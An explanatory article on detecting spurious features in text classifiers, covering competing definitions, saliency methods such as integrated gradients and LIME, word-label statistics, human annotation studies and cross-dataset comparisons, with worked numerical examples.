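# Finding suspected spurious features in text classifiers with saliency and explanation methods

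## What a spurious feature is and how words are scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or praise or complaint. Developers usually build one by collecting labelled texts and running a training algorithm that adjusts the model to match those labels as often as possible. The algorithm does not distinguish patterns that bear on the right answer from patterns that merely accompany it in the training texts. If most of the film reviews that mention Steven Spielberg are favourable, the model learns to treat his name as evidence of a favourable review, and it will look accurate on any test set where the coincidence still holds.

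His name is then a *spurious feature*, a property of the text that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task should measure. A *genuine feature*, such as "terrible" in a review, is relevant to the correct label. Large neural networks don't contain a readable list of rules, so people looking for spurious features usually begin with *candidate features*, which they suspect but have not checked. They can find candidates by ranking words by how important they seem to the trained model, or by using domain knowledge.

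### Three recurring tasks

In sentiment classification, the model labels a text, often a film or product review, as positive or negative. Researchers often use two film review datasets, SST2, whose texts average about 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long. In toxicity classification, the model labels a comment as abusive or not. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that a single toxic phrase makes a whole comment toxic, while a review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. Toxic comments are also scarce, making up 9% of the Wikipedia comments they use.

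Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely not true (contradiction) given another sentence, the premise. The instructions for SNLI, a widely used dataset, gave crowd workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. The workers then wrote hypotheses for other premises. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment in these hypotheses, probably because the example had primed the workers, and that negations such as "nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction. A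 simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67.0% of the SNLI labels right, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation and contradiction are not associated in this way in text that people write under more natural conditions.

### Competing definitions

The working definition above leaves much open because people disagree about "what the task should measure." Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, and arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other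 reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80), and that no human would use the feature (53). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) looks for such features in trained models and uses a definition close to the causal one. Genuine tokens causally affect the label, while spurious tokens only correlate with it. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review changes the correct label, but changing the director's name does not.

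Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, instead compare the training distribution, which reflects how the dataset was assembled, with an ideal target distribution, which represents the task one would like the model to learn. They call a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in the ideal one. Sampling from the ideal distribution is usually far too expensive, so as a substitute they imagine well-trained annotators with relevant expertise labeling texts from the setting where the model will be used.

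In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an image feature has a "meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. For example, a hospital's tag on a hand radiograph may predict the patient's age in some dataset, but it has no clinical bearing on age. They add that such cases ultimately have to be decided by domain expertise.

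Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take by far the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that *every* correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language understanding task. In their view, $p(y \mid x_i)$, the probability of label $y$ given that the text contains word $x_i$, should be the same for every label. For example, "amazing" is correlated with positive reviews, but negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse that association, and a competent speaker would never judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how often reviewers use the word. Gardner and colleagues concede that the word is useful for sorting reviews correctly, but they object to treating that success as evidence that a machine understands language.

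This treats "amazing" the same as "Spielberg", which most people will find odd. Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was amazing", and used it to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it, and vice versa. Suppose reviewers like pizza. Then "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, but replacing it with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment. Now suppose that writers negate exactly half of their adjectives in both favourable and unfavourable sentences. "Delicious" then appears equally often under both labels, so it passes Gardner's test, yet replacing it with "disappointing" flips the sentiment of any sentence that contains it. Real text almost never has this exact balance, so nearly every word fails the test. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth worrying about are those where changing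 the word would *not* change the label, and that identifying them requires some knowledge of the task.

A single feature can also be spurious under one definition and genuine under another. Some IMDB reviewers write their rating into the text, such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues count this as an artifact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from free text, which presumably does not contain the answer. By the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, the rating looks genuine, because the same opinion produced both the prose and the number, so the number is as meaningfully connected to the label as anything else in the review. Under the causal test, the result depends on the review. If "8/10" were changed to "2/10" after three enthusiastic paragraphs, most readers would still call the review favourable. If the same change were made to "Saw it on a plane. 8/10.", the correct label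 would flip. On Gardner's view the rating is spurious, but only in the same sense that the word "amazing" is.

Even the stock example "Spielberg" is not entirely clear-cut. If film-goers in general prefer his films, the correlation also exists in the ideal distribution of film reviews. The word is then not an artifact under Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition, but it is still spurious under Wang and colleagues' definition.

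### Scoring the words of one text

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's prediction, produced without changing the model. The kind most relevant here gives each input token a *saliency score*, a number for how important the token is to the prediction. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model used to make the prediction.

In the methods below, the model turns token $i$ into a vector of numbers $\mathbf{x}_i$, called its embedding, and uses all the embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ to compute a score $f_c(\mathbf{x})$ for class $c$. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c$ gives the rate at which that score changes with each number in $\mathbf{x}_i$.

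**Gradient norm.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, approximated the network near a given input by a linear function, and took the absolute size of each slope as the importance of that dimension. To get one number per token, later users collapse the slopes, often into the vector's length:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2$$

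The result measures sensitivity and has no sign, so a word that pushes towards the class and one that pushes against it can have the same score. Li and colleagues also found a case where it was misleading: a simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its saliency scores gave almost all the weight to the second clause.

**Gradient times input.** Multiplying the slopes by the embedding itself gives a signed score:

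$$s_i = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_c(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

People often debug a linear classifier by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network, so the equivalent score is the gradient times the feature value. The paper also shows where this analogy fails. For example, a function of one variable might rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stay flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero even though it is responsible for the entire rise.

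**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy is to add up the slopes along a path. One chooses a baseline $\mathbf{b}$ that stands for the absence of information (for text, perhaps a zero vector or a placeholder token), moves in $m$ small steps from the baseline to the real input, and averages the gradients met on the way:

$$s_i = (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{b}_i) \cdot \frac{\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{g}_m}{m}$$

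where $\mathbf{g}_k$ is the gradient for token $i$ after $k$ steps, at the point that lies a fraction $k/m$ of the way from the baseline to the input.

For the flat function with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. As the number of steps grows, the sum of all the tokens' scores approaches the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. The user chooses the baseline, and this choice affects the scores.

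**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoid the inside of the model altogether. Their method deletes random subsets of words from the text, runs the model on each mutilated copy, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the outputs. Copies close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

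where $z'$ lists which words copy $z$ still contains, $D$ is its distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The user caps the number of words that may have a nonzero coefficient, and those coefficients are the saliency scores. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, LIME works on any classifier. If the model is strongly nonlinear even in the neighbourhood of the text, though, no linear fit will describe it well.

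**Attention.** Models such as Google's BERT represent each token as a weighted mix of the other tokens, and the weights in this mix are called attention weights. BERT places a summary token at the start of the text, and the classifier bases its label on that token's final vector. Wang and colleagues start with the weight each word receives in the last layer when the network computes this vector. They average over the layer's parallel sets of weights, multiply by the predicted probability, and make the result negative if the predicted label is negative. They chose attention because it is simple and fast, but they warn that earlier work had manipulated attention scores to deceive the people who relied on them.

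These scores measure different things and can disagree. Bastings and colleagues scored one film-review sentence with four methods. The gradient norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. Researchers can test which methods to trust by planting a known shortcut in the data.

### From single texts to a ranked list

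One highlighted review shows little about how a model behaves in general, so researchers pool the scores over a dataset and look at the highest-ranked tokens. The *top-k tokens* are the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, in one input or averaged over many. The pooling method strongly affects which tokens rank highest.

Ribeiro and colleagues sum the absolute weights of word $j$ over all explained texts and take the square root, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$. A word that matters a little in very many texts can then outrank one that matters a lot in a few. Wang and colleagues average over a word's occurrences instead, so words with only a handful of appearances can reach the top by accident. To counter this, they normalise the scores, take logarithms, and subtract a penalty $\lambda/\log(1+c_t)$ that shrinks as the word's count $c_t$ grows. If the scores are signed, a word that pushes towards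 "positive" in half its contexts and towards "negative" in the rest averages out near zero. Pezeshkpour and colleagues find the top-ranked tokens in each text and count how often each token appears among them, so they don't have to compare raw scores between texts.

All such lists consist of single tokens, so they cannot include *abstract features*, which do not belong to any particular token. An example is a large overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis.

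There is an older way to get a ranked list, which needs no model at all. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Left as it is, this favours rarities, since a word that occurs once goes with its label every time. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. Gardner and colleagues proposed a significance test in its place. If $\hat p$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that carry a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected with no association (one third in SNLI, which has three balanced labels), then

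$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Two invented examples show how PMI and $z$ can rank words differently. The first word occurs 12 times in SNLI, 10 of them in contradictions, which gives it an unsmoothed PMI of 0.92 and a $z$ of 3.7. The second occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, which gives it a PMI of 0.08 and a $z$ of 8.0. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words at once, which sets the threshold for $z$ near 5, so only the second word counts as an artifact. In the real data, their two highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out by eye.

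They also explain why such deviations persist. Suppose a writer discards a share $r$ of the negative examples containing "amazing" because they feel unnatural. With two labels and no other bias, a fraction $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with that word will be positive, or two thirds when $r$ is one half. Collecting more data in the same way does not change that fraction, but it makes the deviation easier to detect.

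Neither statistic involves a trained model, and a model may ignore a correlation in the data, so Gardner and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether a model had learned these correlations. They fed single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This is decent evidence that the model had learned the correlations, though one-word inputs are highly unnatural and, as they acknowledge, may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

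### A worked example and three questions

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Spielberg is a good director". To see how the method works, suppose a toy classifier adds up one weight per word and a constant of −0.5, then converts the total into a probability that the text is positive.

| | Spielberg | is | a | good | director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

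The total is 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. Because this model is so simple, the saliency methods all give the same scores. The slope for each word is its weight. Gradient times input gives the same number, and so do integrated gradients with an empty text as the baseline. The five scores sum to 3.0, the difference between the empty text's total of −0.5 and this text's total of 2.5. LIME, fitted to the totals, would also recover the weights. Attention does not apply, since the model has none. The top two tokens are "good" and "Spielberg", and the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

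Yet the ranking does not show that one of them is spurious, and the training data may not either. If each word occurred in 120 training reviews, 100 of them positive, in a collection with equal numbers of both labels, the words would have the same PMI and the same $z$ of 7.3. A reader who singles out "Spielberg" as suspicious does so because they know what a film director is.

The ranking is relevant to *reliance*, meaning whether the model's prediction changes when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same. The direct check is a *counterfactual edit*, which alters one feature and leaves everything else unchanged as far as possible. Replacing Spielberg with an unknown director, whose name has a weight of zero, lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.79. The label stays positive because of "good". In "Spielberg is a dull director", where "dull" has a weight of −0.9, the probability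 is 0.52 and the model calls the sentence positive. With the unknown name, the probability drops to 0.25 and the label becomes negative. So the model relies on the name, and whether that produces a visible error depends on the rest of the sentence. The weights of a toy model already imply these results, but in a deep network a high saliency score is only a reason to try the edit.

Whether the feature is *spurious* depends on the task, so experiments on the model alone cannot settle it. Changing "good" to "bad" (weight −1.6) lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.35, a far bigger effect than the director's name has, but this is how a sentiment classifier should behave. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes two kinds of test that reflect this. An invariance test changes something the analyst believes is irrelevant, and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity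 test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label, and the prediction should change with it. The edits may look identical, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which test each edit belongs to.

Whether to remove a spurious feature's influence depends on the kind of feature, as Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They describe each feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name is low on both, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. The toy classifier, for example, gets both sentences right when the weight of "Spielberg" is set to zero. The word "not" in an inference pair does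 not suffice for a contradiction, which is why researchers list it among the spurious features, but it is often necessary, and without it even a human could not tell what the label should be. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary features like this from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. A model that relies on "not" needs instead to learn more about how the word combines with those around it.

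Whether a classifier should use a feature also depends on its purpose. A firm that sorts reviews from a single website, where people will keep writing ratings like "8/10", may sensibly let the classifier use them even if a researcher would call them spurious. A word that names a group of people may predict toxicity quite reliably on some site, but the operator may still refuse to let it count against a comment, even though this makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

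## Newsgroup posts and film reviews: people judge the words a model ranks highly

The most direct way to sort a ranked list of words into spurious and genuine ones is to ask people. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a support vector machine that separated posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup. The posts come from 20 newsgroups, a long-standing benchmark collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. But when they explained its predictions with LIME, their word-deletion method, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

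The held-out posts had the same headers, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. A blog post about LIME, the explanation method, describes a second classifier trained on the same two groups and checks, for one post, whether it relied on header words. The classifier gave the post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If those weights are faithful, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.31. It fell to about that, which is enough to flip the label.

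Stripping the headers does not solve the problem, because the classifier then uses the names of frequent posters. In Data Skeptic's interview *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said that the name "Keith" appeared in 12% of the atheism posts and in none of the Christian ones. Many researchers had published classifiers for this task without noticing that the classifiers would fail on other data. In an earlier experiment by another group, participants looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and also missed the problem.

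### Lay people clean a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test the classifier on text from outside the newsgroups. It had scored 94.0% on newsgroup posts but scored 57.3% on these pages, where guessing would score 50%. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of the suspect words by hand, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the pages. Accuracy on the posts therefore favored the first version, even though it did worse on the pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mostly chose the second version after seeing explanations of up to six words for each of six posts.

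Ten other workers then each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five new people. A third round turned the resulting 50 classifiers into 250. The workers had no training in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed.

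The workers' deletions improved accuracy on the web pages, and the classifiers' accuracies moved closer together from round to round. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three people took just under 11 minutes. A chain removed 200 words on average when an algorithm picked posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible, compared with 157 when the posts were random. The classifiers were also more accurate when the algorithm picked the posts. At least half of the workers chose 174 of those 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

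The results on the web pages are stronger evidence than agreement alone, because they show that the deleted words had been hurting the classifier on texts from elsewhere. The experiment did not include workers who deleted words without seeing explanations, for example from a list of the most common words in each group, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to LIME. The task was also easy, because people can see that "Host" is irrelevant without knowing much about religion.

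### Training a second classifier to judge the words

People can't review every word in a large vocabulary, so in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had people label a few hundred words and trained a second classifier to judge the rest. They used four datasets of short texts. Sentences from IMDB film reviews and Kindle book reviews were labeled for sentiment, while tweets and sentences from Wikipedia comments were labeled for toxicity.

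They first fitted a logistic regression, like the toy classifier in the previous section, to each dataset. They kept the words with the largest weights (coefficients), between 270 and 366 per dataset. Two annotators then marked a subset of these words as spurious or genuine. A word counted as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

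The next step was to estimate each word's *treatment effect*, the difference the word makes to the label when its surroundings stay the same. Nobody edited any sentences for this. For every sentence $s$ that contains word $w$, Wang and Culotta removed $w$ and took up to five words on either side. They turned this context into a vector with BERT and searched the dataset for the most similar context in a sentence $s^*$ without $w$. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the estimated effect over the word's $N$ sentences is

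$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} \left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

For example, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so this pair adds 0 to the sum. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive and matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which is negative, so this pair adds 2 and makes "refreshing" look genuine. The second pair also shows a weakness of the method, because "rare" is hardly a criticism and the words that made its sentence negative probably came later, outside the matched context.

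Because good matches are often missing, Wang and Culotta gave the second classifier the word's original coefficient and several measures of how close its matches were, as well as the treatment effect. Match quality was very informative. For film reviews, the average similarity of a word's matches had a coefficient of 1.3 in this classifier and the treatment effect only 0.8, and closer matches made it more likely to class a word as genuine. Presumably reviewers use words of praise and blame in stock phrases, which are easy to match, so the classifier may partly be recognising the contexts in which such words typically appear.

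The table reports AUC, the chance that the word classifier rates a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. For the last row, Wang and Culotta trained the word classifier on the other dataset with the same task, for instance on Kindle words when testing on film words.

| | IMDB | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words labelled spurious | 90 | 119 | 40 | 72 |
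| Words labelled genuine | 174 | 100 | 73 | 45 |
| AUC, same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, transfer | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

The two figures for tweets may be swapped, since Wang and Culotta write that transfer made the score for tweets 6% worse. Either way, labels from one dataset are useful on another, which helps because labelling takes the most work. The scores are high enough to use for choosing which words a person should check first, but too low for deleting words without a check. The classifier trained on Kindle words ranked "intelligent" among the five film-review words most likely to be spurious, and the one trained on tweets ranked "pathetic" in its top five. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to words that occur too rarely to have good matches.

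They then deleted words from the original classifiers, starting with the most suspicious. They measured the effect on a *minority group*, where the spurious word points to the wrong label (such as negative sentences containing "Spielberg"), and a *majority group*, where it points to the right one. Performance on the minority group rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews, but performance on the majority group fell by about 20% for both. Overall performance declined because the majority group was larger.

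The gain on the minority group is weak evidence that the words are spurious. Every sentence in that group contains a word that misleads the classifier, so removing such words is bound to help. Deleting "good" would also help with negative sentences that contain it. Better evidence comes from the film reviews, where deleting words in the classifier's order worked much better than deleting them in random order.

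### Finding the closest text with the opposite label

A follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), presents a method for finding genuine words instead. For each word with a large coefficient, the method finds the most similar context that has the opposite label and contains a different high-coefficient word. For instance, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977. The method treats a word as genuine if its best match scores above 0.95.

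The method flagged 32 words in film reviews as genuine, and annotators agreed on 27. In Kindle reviews, it flagged 23, and they agreed on 19. About five in six of the flagged words were right, but the method missed most of the genuine words, since the annotators had found 76 among the high-coefficient Kindle words alone. A word that fails the test is only a candidate spurious word, because it may be genuine but lack a close match.

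Wang and Culotta used the flagged words to weaken spurious features without having to identify them. They replaced each flagged word with an antonym from a dictionary, reversed the text's label, and added the new text to the training data. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" is a negative Kindle review, and "free" was common in negative reviews. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" produced a positive example that still contained "free", so the word now appeared with both labels. The coefficient for "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92.

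The tests used ordinary reviews and versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The table shows percentage accuracy for full-length film reviews and Kindle sentences.

| Training data | IMDB, original | IMDB, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| With antonyms for words the method flagged | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
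| With antonyms for words people chose from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| With texts edited by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

The automatic method helps considerably on edited reviews, and a list of under 300 words chosen by people does nearly as well as having people rewrite 1,707 reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original reviews to the loss of spurious correlations that still hold there. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on human-edited texts improved accuracy on edited film reviews without lowering it on the original ones. Clumsy antonym substitutions probably account for part of the loss.

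### Can people recognise a spurious word on sight?

All of these methods depend on people's judgements of single words, which are used to delete the words, train a second classifier or check its output. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports that most such studies of text classification asked people which words in an explanation were relevant. With the tool in *XMD* (2022), a user can click on a word once to have the model ignore it in every example. *FIND* (2020) displays a neural network's internal features as word clouds and lets people switch them off, but people still have to decide what is irrelevant to the task.

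The assumption is safe for "Posting" and "Keith", but it fails for "Chicago" in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). The data were 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by paid writers who had not stayed there. A classifier learned to treat "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. The word is a clue because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. To most readers, though, the link looks like a coincidence that should be removed.

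Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model emulates human judgement from tasks in which it discovers patterns that people don't know. Sentiment classification is the first kind of task, and an annotator who knows English can say how "boring" affects a review's sentiment. Detecting fake reviews is the second kind. Even after a tutorial on the patterns, people classified only about 60% of the reviews correctly, compared with 86.3% for a simple linear classifier, so they can't reliably judge which features are spurious.

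The newsgroup data contain a milder case of the same problem. In the Data Skeptic interview, Ribeiro called lower-case "god" a useful pattern because it is more common in atheist posts. The pattern may well carry over to other websites, which would make it genuine by the standard of generalisation, but it is spurious by the causal test because capitalising the "g" does not turn an atheist's post into a Christian's. Two annotators could therefore disagree about it without either making a mistake. Annotators agreed on 96% of the words in Wang and Culotta's lists, but this may only mean that they shared a definition.

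Judging a word on its own also ignores context. Wang and Culotta give the example of "joke", which is praise in a remark about someone's funny jokes and an insult in "This movie is a joke".

### Misreading the highlights

To judge whether a word should matter to a model, people first need to see how much it does. Explanations usually show this by colouring the important words more strongly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers interpret the colours accurately. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one chosen word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random and did not come from a model. If readers went by colour alone, nothing else about a word would affect its rating.

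Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but word length also mattered. At the same colour, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise is probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually during the session. Participants also rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral ones, which suggests that they were partly reporting what would have mattered to *them*. One participant gave a coloured full stop a 3 because they were unsure why the end of a sentence would be important.

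That last bias is a problem for anyone looking for spurious features, because names, header words and punctuation are mostly neutral in sentiment, so a reader may underrate the words that need attention. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores for sentiment. Word length had an effect in all three studies. The German study did not test the effect of a word's sentiment, and the third study did not find it again.

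In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect of word length with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the colour of an adjacent word affects how important a word seems. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made it seem less important. When the colours came from a real model's scores, neighbours also distorted the ratings, but in a different pattern. Readers might therefore misjudge a two-word name such as "Steven Spielberg" when the model relies on only one of the words.

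Neither study asked anyone to delete words, so we don't know how much these errors would change a list of suspects. Some are easy to avoid, since the effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar chart. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors removed the upward creep but distorted the effect of word length in a new way, and most of the other biases remained after both changes. The workers who cleaned the newsgroup classifier saw bars as well as highlighted text, so word length may have misled them less than it misled Schuff's participants.

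## Product and restaurant reviews: comparing important words across datasets

A classifier may give weight to "good" in every kind of review but to "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Comparing the important words in two datasets could therefore replace some of the manual sorting described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues rank the words a model attends to, lower the rank of those that matter just as much in a second dataset, and replace each remaining word with similar ones to see whether the model's accuracy changes. People check the lists only at the end.

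The researchers trained one BERT classifier on 67,349 sentences from SST-2, then ran it on the same sentences and on restaurant reviews from Yelp. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and ran it on 10,000 new kitchen reviews and 10,000 electronics reviews.

### Ranking, subtracting and swapping

The first step averages each word's signed attention score (attention times predicted probability, with a minus sign for negative predictions) over its occurrences. Wang and colleagues turn this average, $\bar a_t$ for word $t$, into an importance score:

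$$\hat I_t = \log \frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_u \bar a_u} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for rare words.

As an invented example, suppose "Spielberg" occurs in 20 film reviews. In 18 of them, the model predicts a positive label with probability 0.9 and the name's attention is 0.30, so each review contributes 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. In the other two, the model predicts a negative label with probability 0.8 and the name's attention is 0.10, so each contributes −0.8 × 0.10 = −0.08. The average is 0.235. If the averages of all words add up to 50, the name's share is 0.0047, and the logarithm of that is −5.36. With $\lambda = 6$ the penalty is 1.97, so the final score is −7.33. A word with the same average that occurred only once would score −14.02.

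The penalty lowers the scores of rare names, which are often the words one is looking for. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) adds spurious words to texts so that models cannot learn much from the texts, and it deliberately picks words that are rare and strongly associated with one label, such as "Nolan". The size of the penalty also matters. The top 50 words with $\lambda$ at 4 and at 10 have only 56% in common, although Wang and colleagues call their method not very sensitive to $\lambda$.

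The second step rescales the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts those in dataset B from those in dataset A:

$$d_t = \tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B}, \qquad \tilde I_t = \frac{\hat I_t - \min_u \hat I_u}{\max_u \hat I_u - \min_u \hat I_u}$$

If the film-review scores run from −16 to −6, "Spielberg" gets 0.87. The name is rare in restaurant reviews and receives little attention there, so it might get 0.25, a difference of 0.62. "Good" might score 0.95 in both, a difference of 0. But "ambitious" might score 0.85 in film reviews and 0.30 in restaurant reviews, and its difference of 0.55 would keep it near the top even though it is genuine praise that people rarely give restaurants.

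The third step is meant to remove words like "ambitious". For each word near the top of the list, Wang and colleagues collect similar words from WordNet (a dictionary database), DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia) and a set of word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. They put each substitute into every sentence that contains the original word and measure the model's accuracy before and after. If the difference is below a threshold, they drop the word from the list. They reason that replacing "ambitious" with a synonym should not change the prediction, whereas a model that relies on a particular name may change its prediction when that name is replaced with another.

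In one example, a review calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but says he disappointed this time. The model labels the review positive, but correctly labels it negative when "Lee" or "Scott" replaces "Spielberg".

Suppose the model misclassifies two of the 20 invented reviews, both mixed like this one, for an accuracy of 0.90. Without "Spielberg", it classifies those two correctly but misclassifies five lukewarm favourable reviews, so accuracy falls to 0.75 and the name stays on the list. If it misclassified only two lukewarm reviews, accuracy would still be 0.90 and the name would drop off the list as genuine, even though four predictions had changed. Counting changed predictions would avoid this.

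Some substitutes also fit badly in the sentence. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one kitchen review flips the prediction from negative to positive, but the odd grammar of the edited phrase, "keep loaf I made fresh", may be partly responsible.

### Words with negative scores

The published formula for the first step fails for words associated with negative reviews if the averages of all words add up to a positive number. "Terrible" occurs mostly in reviews that the model labels negative, so its average is below zero. Dividing that average by a positive total gives a negative share, which has no logarithm. If the total is negative, the formula fails for words like "terrific" instead. Dividing by the total has no other important effect, because it shifts every word's logarithm by the same amount and the rescaling in the second step removes that shift.

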